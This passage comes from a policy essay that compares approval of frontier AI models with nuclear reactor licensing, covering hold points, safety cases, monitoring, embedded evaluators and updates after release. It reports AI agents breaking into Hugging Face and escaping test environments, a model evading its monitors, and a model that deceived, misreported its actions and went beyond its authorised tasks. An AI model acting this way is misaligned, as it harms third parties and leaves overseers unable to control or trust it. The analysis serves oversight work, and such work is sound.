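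Outside testers currently do not always receive the final version of a model. Apollo had a nearly final version of Astra. METR had an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Testing a stronger version is cautious when the test sets an upper limit on capability, but not necessarily when it measures behaviour, because later training could make the model behave better or worse.

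Products also change after release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that use the same model. Results from single tasks may not apply to an agent that runs continuously. A regulator could let developers make minor changes after repeating a fixed sample of the tests, but a change as large as continuous operation should probably require new tests.

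### Ways to strengthen the evidence

Testing a model on unseen tasks removes some of these problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that information about those flaws had reached the training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that its advantage was real. Unseen tasks stop a developer from training on the test, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. The regulator also has to think of the right tasks. AISI modelled its September test on recent incidents, and it calls finding new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

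The luck in repeated attempts is easier to deal with. If a developer may try ten times, and the regulator wants a model with a 0.1% failure rate to have at most a 5% chance of passing at least once, each attempt must include about 5,300 clean runs, instead of the 3,000 needed for a single attempt. The regulator would need to know about every attempt, including private ones. Drug regulation offers a partial precedent. According to Carpenter and Ezell, every drug under study in the United States must be registered with the Food and Drug Administration. But a larger test does not show whether retraining cured the tendency or only hid it. After a failure, the developer should therefore have to explain the cause and take a different test of the same tendency.

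A safety case could supply some of the missing analysis. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Such an explanation could be wrong, but it lets a developer use a kind of argument that reactor engineers rely on. They assume that a pipe breaks and show that the rest of the plant would keep the reactor safe. Similarly, a developer could assume that its model will sometimes act outside its scope, and show that monitoring, restricted permissions and isolation from other systems would prevent serious harm. People design these measures, so a regulator could check them more as it checks parts of a reactor. Even so, a monitor that stopped 99% of 1,000 daily failures would miss ten a day.

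This is probably the best available substitute for a safety analysis, but the multiplication behind the ten is optimistic. It works only if the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and a model that can cause harm subtly may also be harder to catch. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to do so during certain sabotage tasks, and its written reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. AISI also warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve, according to Help Net Security. The safety case would therefore need new evidence for each generation of models, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

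A regulator could also limit the first release. Drug trials start with a small number of people, and a new reactor starts at low power. If a model were limited to 1,000 runs a day at first, a failure rate of 0.1% would cause about one failure a day, and people could investigate each one. After 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.01%. These runs would also be real use, in which the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied mentioned a test much less often.

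The limited release would help only if somebody noticed the failures and the first customers were reasonably similar to later ones. A criminal might not be among the first customers, or might wait until the model was more widely available. Even an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate would allow 100 failures a day at a million runs a day, so the regulator would have to expand access in several steps. Small steps and good monitoring could provide reasonable assurance against mistakes that people can detect and repair. They offer much less protection against a failure that would be disastrous even once, because there might be no evidence of it until it happened.

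## What must wait for the tests, and who decides that they were passed

Fuel loading is a natural hold point for a reactor because a defective plant without fuel can stand idle for months without endangering its neighbours. The 103(g) finding comes just before fuel is loaded, the step that creates the hazard.

A reactor can be tested before fuel is loaded, but a frontier model has no equivalent stage. Training adjusts the same weights that the finished model uses, so a half-trained copy already has some of the finished model's abilities, and testers can only find out what it does by running it. If a regulator checked the model only once, before release, thieves might already have copied it, employees might have been using it for weeks, and it would have acted on computers during its tests.

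### Harm before release

Later checks can't control a stolen model, because the thief can run or fine-tune it wherever there are enough chips. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research organisation. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. The higher levels are for attacks by states. Companies may have improved since then, but a developer still has to secure the data centre before training produces anything worth stealing.

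Developers also use models internally before they release them. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, first among the five main challenges for approval regulation. Developers have a strong temptation to use a model internally without approval, because a model that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor, and outsiders would see no new product.

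A model can also do harm while it is being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because the testing made it possible.

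The premise that the dangerous step comes after the tests is therefore false for current frontier models. This also means a regulator could not sensibly give AI developers the freedom that the combined licence gives a company to work ahead of the NRC's findings "at its own risk". That freedom is fair when the risk is mainly financial and falls on the company, but in July another company suffered the break-in. The regulator would need several hold points, each before a step that adds a new way to do harm.

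### Four hold points

The table sets out one possible sequence. It is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Step that has to wait | What the step makes possible | Check before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run, or continuing it past an agreed amount of computation | Theft of a more capable model | An outside team fails to copy a dummy file from the data centre. Tests of the latest checkpoint agree with the developer's forecast. |
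| Giving the model tools, such as the ability to run programs | Actions on other computers | Human attackers and an older model fail to get out of the test environment. In a drill, staff stop every agent within ten minutes. |
| Letting employees use the model for ordinary work | Changes to the company's code, data and safeguards | The model passes behaviour tests on the kinds of work planned for it. It cannot alter its own monitoring or training without a person's approval. |
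| Release | Use by very many people, some of them malicious | The exact configuration that customers will get meets the full list of criteria. |

The regulator has to decide how often to check the model during the training run. If it checks each time the total computation doubles, the developer will do half of the whole run between the last two checks. In a four-month run at a steady pace, that is two months, which is long enough for an unexpected ability to appear and go unnoticed. Extra checks in the second half would shorten the gap. The run should also pause during each check, or the developer will already have a more capable model by the time the results arrive. Pausing is less wasteful than it would be on a building site, because the chips can do other work.

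Before a model gets **tools**, the inspection should mainly cover the test environment. Reactor builders likewise test the containment building before any fuel goes in. Because people design the environment's barriers, a regulator can write many of the acceptance criteria before training. But a more capable model may quickly find a way out that an older one missed. The developer should therefore add tools gradually, starting with no network and moving on to a simulated one, much as operators raise a new reactor's power in stages.

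This hold point also needs a rule for warnings. At Vogtle, NRC staff would not accept an ITAAC entry while a related inspection finding was open. An AI regulator could suspend a model's access to tools after any escape from a test environment, until the developer had explained and fixed it. That rule would have forced a decision on the warnings OpenAI saw before July, but it could not have helped with those that nobody noticed. Stopping at this step seems practical. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that OpenAI said in September it would temporarily halt training of its top models on tasks involving external tools.

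**Internal use** is harder to regulate because it has no clear beginning. A few researchers try out a checkpoint, a few more find it useful, and eventually it is writing much of the company's code. A regulator could define the start by the number of users or by the systems the model can change, but it would also need to repeat its review periodically. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a possible template for such reviews. METR assessed each participating company instead of a single model, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. It intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. *Certified Safe* also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in the industry, who may be the only people able to report that a model is in use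 without approval.

Release may need two steps. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Publishing the weights should therefore come later and require stronger evidence.

Hold points delay useful work, and each one gives the developer another chance to press for leniency. They also give the developer little of the certainty that a reactor company gets from a combined licence, because a model that passes one check may still fail the next.

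### The cost of refusing a finished product

It is harder to fail a product in a test when the product is hard to abandon. Egan (2022), in *Vogtle Unit 3 Receives Important NRC Finding*, cites a January 2022 estimate of $32 billion to $34 billion for the two new Vogtle units. By the time of the finding, the project was years late and billions of dollars over budget, and two of its co-owners had sued over the overruns. If half of the lower estimate was for Unit 3 and the money cost 5% a year, each day of waiting would have cost about $2.2 million, and another month of tests about $66 million.

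There is no sign that this led the NRC to approve a plant that did not meet its criteria. Setting the criteria early probably helped. If the heat exchanger had transferred too little heat, NRC staff would only have had to point to a figure that the company had accepted ten years before. Without that figure, they would have had to argue with the owners' engineers about how much heat transfer was enough, while a finished plant waited to operate.

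An AI regulator would probably face more financial pressure than a reactor regulator to decide quickly, but less pressure not to refuse outright. Georgia Power expected the new units to serve its customers for 60 to 80 years, so a three-month delay would use up at most about 0.4% of that time. An AI model that leads its rivals for a year would lose a quarter of that lead to the same delay. But a refusal would cost the developer less than it would cost a reactor's owner, since the developer can retrain the model.

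Time pressure matters because the most informative tests can be slow. A developer that wants an answer in two weeks will prefer short tasks to week-long ones. If the regulator sets a minimum duration for the final tests before training starts, the developer can plan its launch around them, and nobody has to negotiate the duration under competitive pressure.

### Developers that stop themselves

A developer may hold back a model even when no regulator requires it to. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what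 it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

This refusal came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and no law appears to have required it. It also shows an advantage of a developer's own judgement over a fixed list of criteria. If nobody had thought, before training, to include a criterion on honest reporting, a regulator bound by the list might have had to approve the model.

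But without knowing the tests and their pass marks, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a later model meets the standard that this one missed. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal notes that the original report did not name them. The decision was also easier than refusing a reactor, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra, had added two more models to the series the week before, and was preparing others, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The same article quotes Jain as saying that the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. She said that internal development also has to be safe, but her remark suggests that the standard there is lower.

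A company that promises to pause can also withdraw the promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a new version of its safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, because a less careful company may overtake a careful one that pauses alone. But Anthropic removed its own hold point in a year when competition made it harder to keep.

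Southern Nuclear could not have dropped an ITAAC entry in this way, because it needed the NRC's approval. A binding rule would also address Anthropic's worry about competitors, at least within one country, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. It would be sensible for the regulator to enforce a minimum and for the developer to remain free to hold back a model that meets it.

### A national regulator

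Only a government can make a test result binding on a developer that disagrees with it. American authorities mostly act after the fact. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if the state wins, the suit will not have held back any of the models involved.

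To decide whether a model had passed, a national regulator would need:

- the model itself, including earlier checkpoints, with enough computing power to repeat tests and run its own;
- complete records of the developer's tests, including those the model failed;
- the logs of internal use and of any escape from a test environment;
- the right to question employees without the company choosing them;
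- the legal power to stop a run or a release while it investigates.

It would also need people with the expertise to use all this. The NRC inspected only a sample of the work at Vogtle, so its finding depended on experts who could choose the right sample and recognise defects. The agency is now losing such people. FedScoop reports above-normal attrition and a White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 that would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May. He expected interns and fellows to replace them.

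These losses do not show that the NRC has approved anything unsafe. But a 103(g) finding would be worded the same whether it relied on the work of experienced inspectors or new recruits, and the public could not easily tell the difference. An AI regulator would start with the same weakness, because it would have no senior inspectors and would presumably have to compete with developers to hire the few people who know the subject.

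### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Six days later more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the company.

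Anthropic has come fairly close to its promise with one organisation, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

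Excluding the architecture is awkward for an approval scheme, because it is part of what a regulator would approve before training. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The restriction would be less necessary for a government inspector with a legal duty of secrecy.

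Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish. Another evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could build capacity that the field badly needs. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

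OpenAI's terms are further from what Altman promised. In November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks on site, takes no payment, and can see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

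A more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn nothing from this assessment about the period between training and release, when the July incident took place. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but no public authority will.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Employees who are not on an approved list can approach the assessors, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report that managers had ignored a warning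 might well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Deeper relationships are plausible, since Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz seems right that the work is valuable and that OpenAI allowed it voluntarily, but that it does not fulfil the pledge.

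The investigation of the July break-in shows how much the terms matter. OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the start of the behaviour, more than two months earlier. Three researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

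If all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they spent a total of 144 hours on site, compared with the NRC's 143,000 inspection hours at Vogtle. The comparison is unfair because the NRC's total covers a decade and includes indirect work, while the researchers also worked off site and wrote a 91-page report. Even so, a difference of about a thousandfold suggests that AI evaluators have so far had much less time than reactor inspectors had.

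According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. These requirements would also suit a regulator checking whether a developer had fixed the cause of a failed test.

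Timing is another point of conflict. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September give the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But whoever controls the hold point has to know about any problem at once, or the model could move on to its next stage before the developer has fixed it.

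None of these evaluators can stop a run or a release. They can publish, which puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner, like an NRC inspector at Vogtle, works for an agency with legal powers. Embedded evaluators could do much of the inspection in an approval scheme if the regulator chose them, paid them and received their unredacted findings, but the regulator should still decide whether the tests were passed.

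### An international body

A national finding does not bind developers in other countries. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regimes, and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries whose regimes the agency has not certified. The threat of losing access to chips could be effective because many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

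Such an agency could work without testing every model, but it would need each national regulator's criteria and findings, including refusals, and access to large data centres to look for undeclared training runs. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for a secret training run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chips are computing, which should make the method easier for governments to accept.

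This would help find hidden runs, but it would not reveal whether a national regulator had been too lenient with its own country's leading developer. To check this, the agency would have to repeat some of the tests on the model itself. A government that regards the model as vital to its security is unlikely to give foreign inspectors that access. The agency could make weak national regimes harder to maintain, but it would still depend on the strong ones to report their findings honestly.

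### Updates after approval

The ITAAC lapse when the NRC makes the 103(g) finding, and other rules then govern changes to the plant. This works because a reactor changes slowly. An AI product may change every week as the developer fine-tunes the model, rewrites its instructions, adjusts the safeguards or adds tools. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the developer's routine tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41).

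Many of the criteria for a model should therefore remain in force as long as anyone can use it. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator issue "instructions for continued safety" with the approval, setting out what the developer must keep doing after deployment. In reactor terms, a criterion such as staying within the assigned scope would move from the ITAAC to the technical specifications.

The regulator could not examine every weekly change, so it would have to sort them in advance:

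- The developer could correct an instruction or tighten a safeguard after repeating a fixed set of tests, and report the change afterwards.
- Fine-tuning the weights would require new tasks as well as the old ones.
- New tools, much longer runs or a less restricted version for selected customers would need the regulator's approval, since they change what the model can do in the world.
- Further training beyond a set amount of computation would make it a new model, which would have to go back through the earlier hold points.

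The developer would decide for itself which changes needed prior approval, as a reactor licensee does with Tier 2 information. This would be riskier for AI, because a small change to the weights can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. The regulator should therefore inspect a random sample of the changes the developer classed as minor. It should also compare the current product with the version that originally passed, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

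An approved model can also become more dangerous without being updated, as users discover better ways to elicit its abilities and criminals find ways round its safeguards. Reactor licensing has no close parallel to this, since a pump does not become more powerful when people find new ways to use it. Approval of a model could expire after a year unless the model passed tests that used the latest methods.

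If a model failed those later tests, the regulator could order the developer to withdraw it, provided that the developer still controlled the weights. By then hospitals and businesses might rely on it, and the pressure to leave it running could be as strong as the earlier pressure to pass it. Developers should therefore have to keep the last version that passed ready for use, so that the regulator can suspend a faulty update without cutting off everyone who depends on the service.
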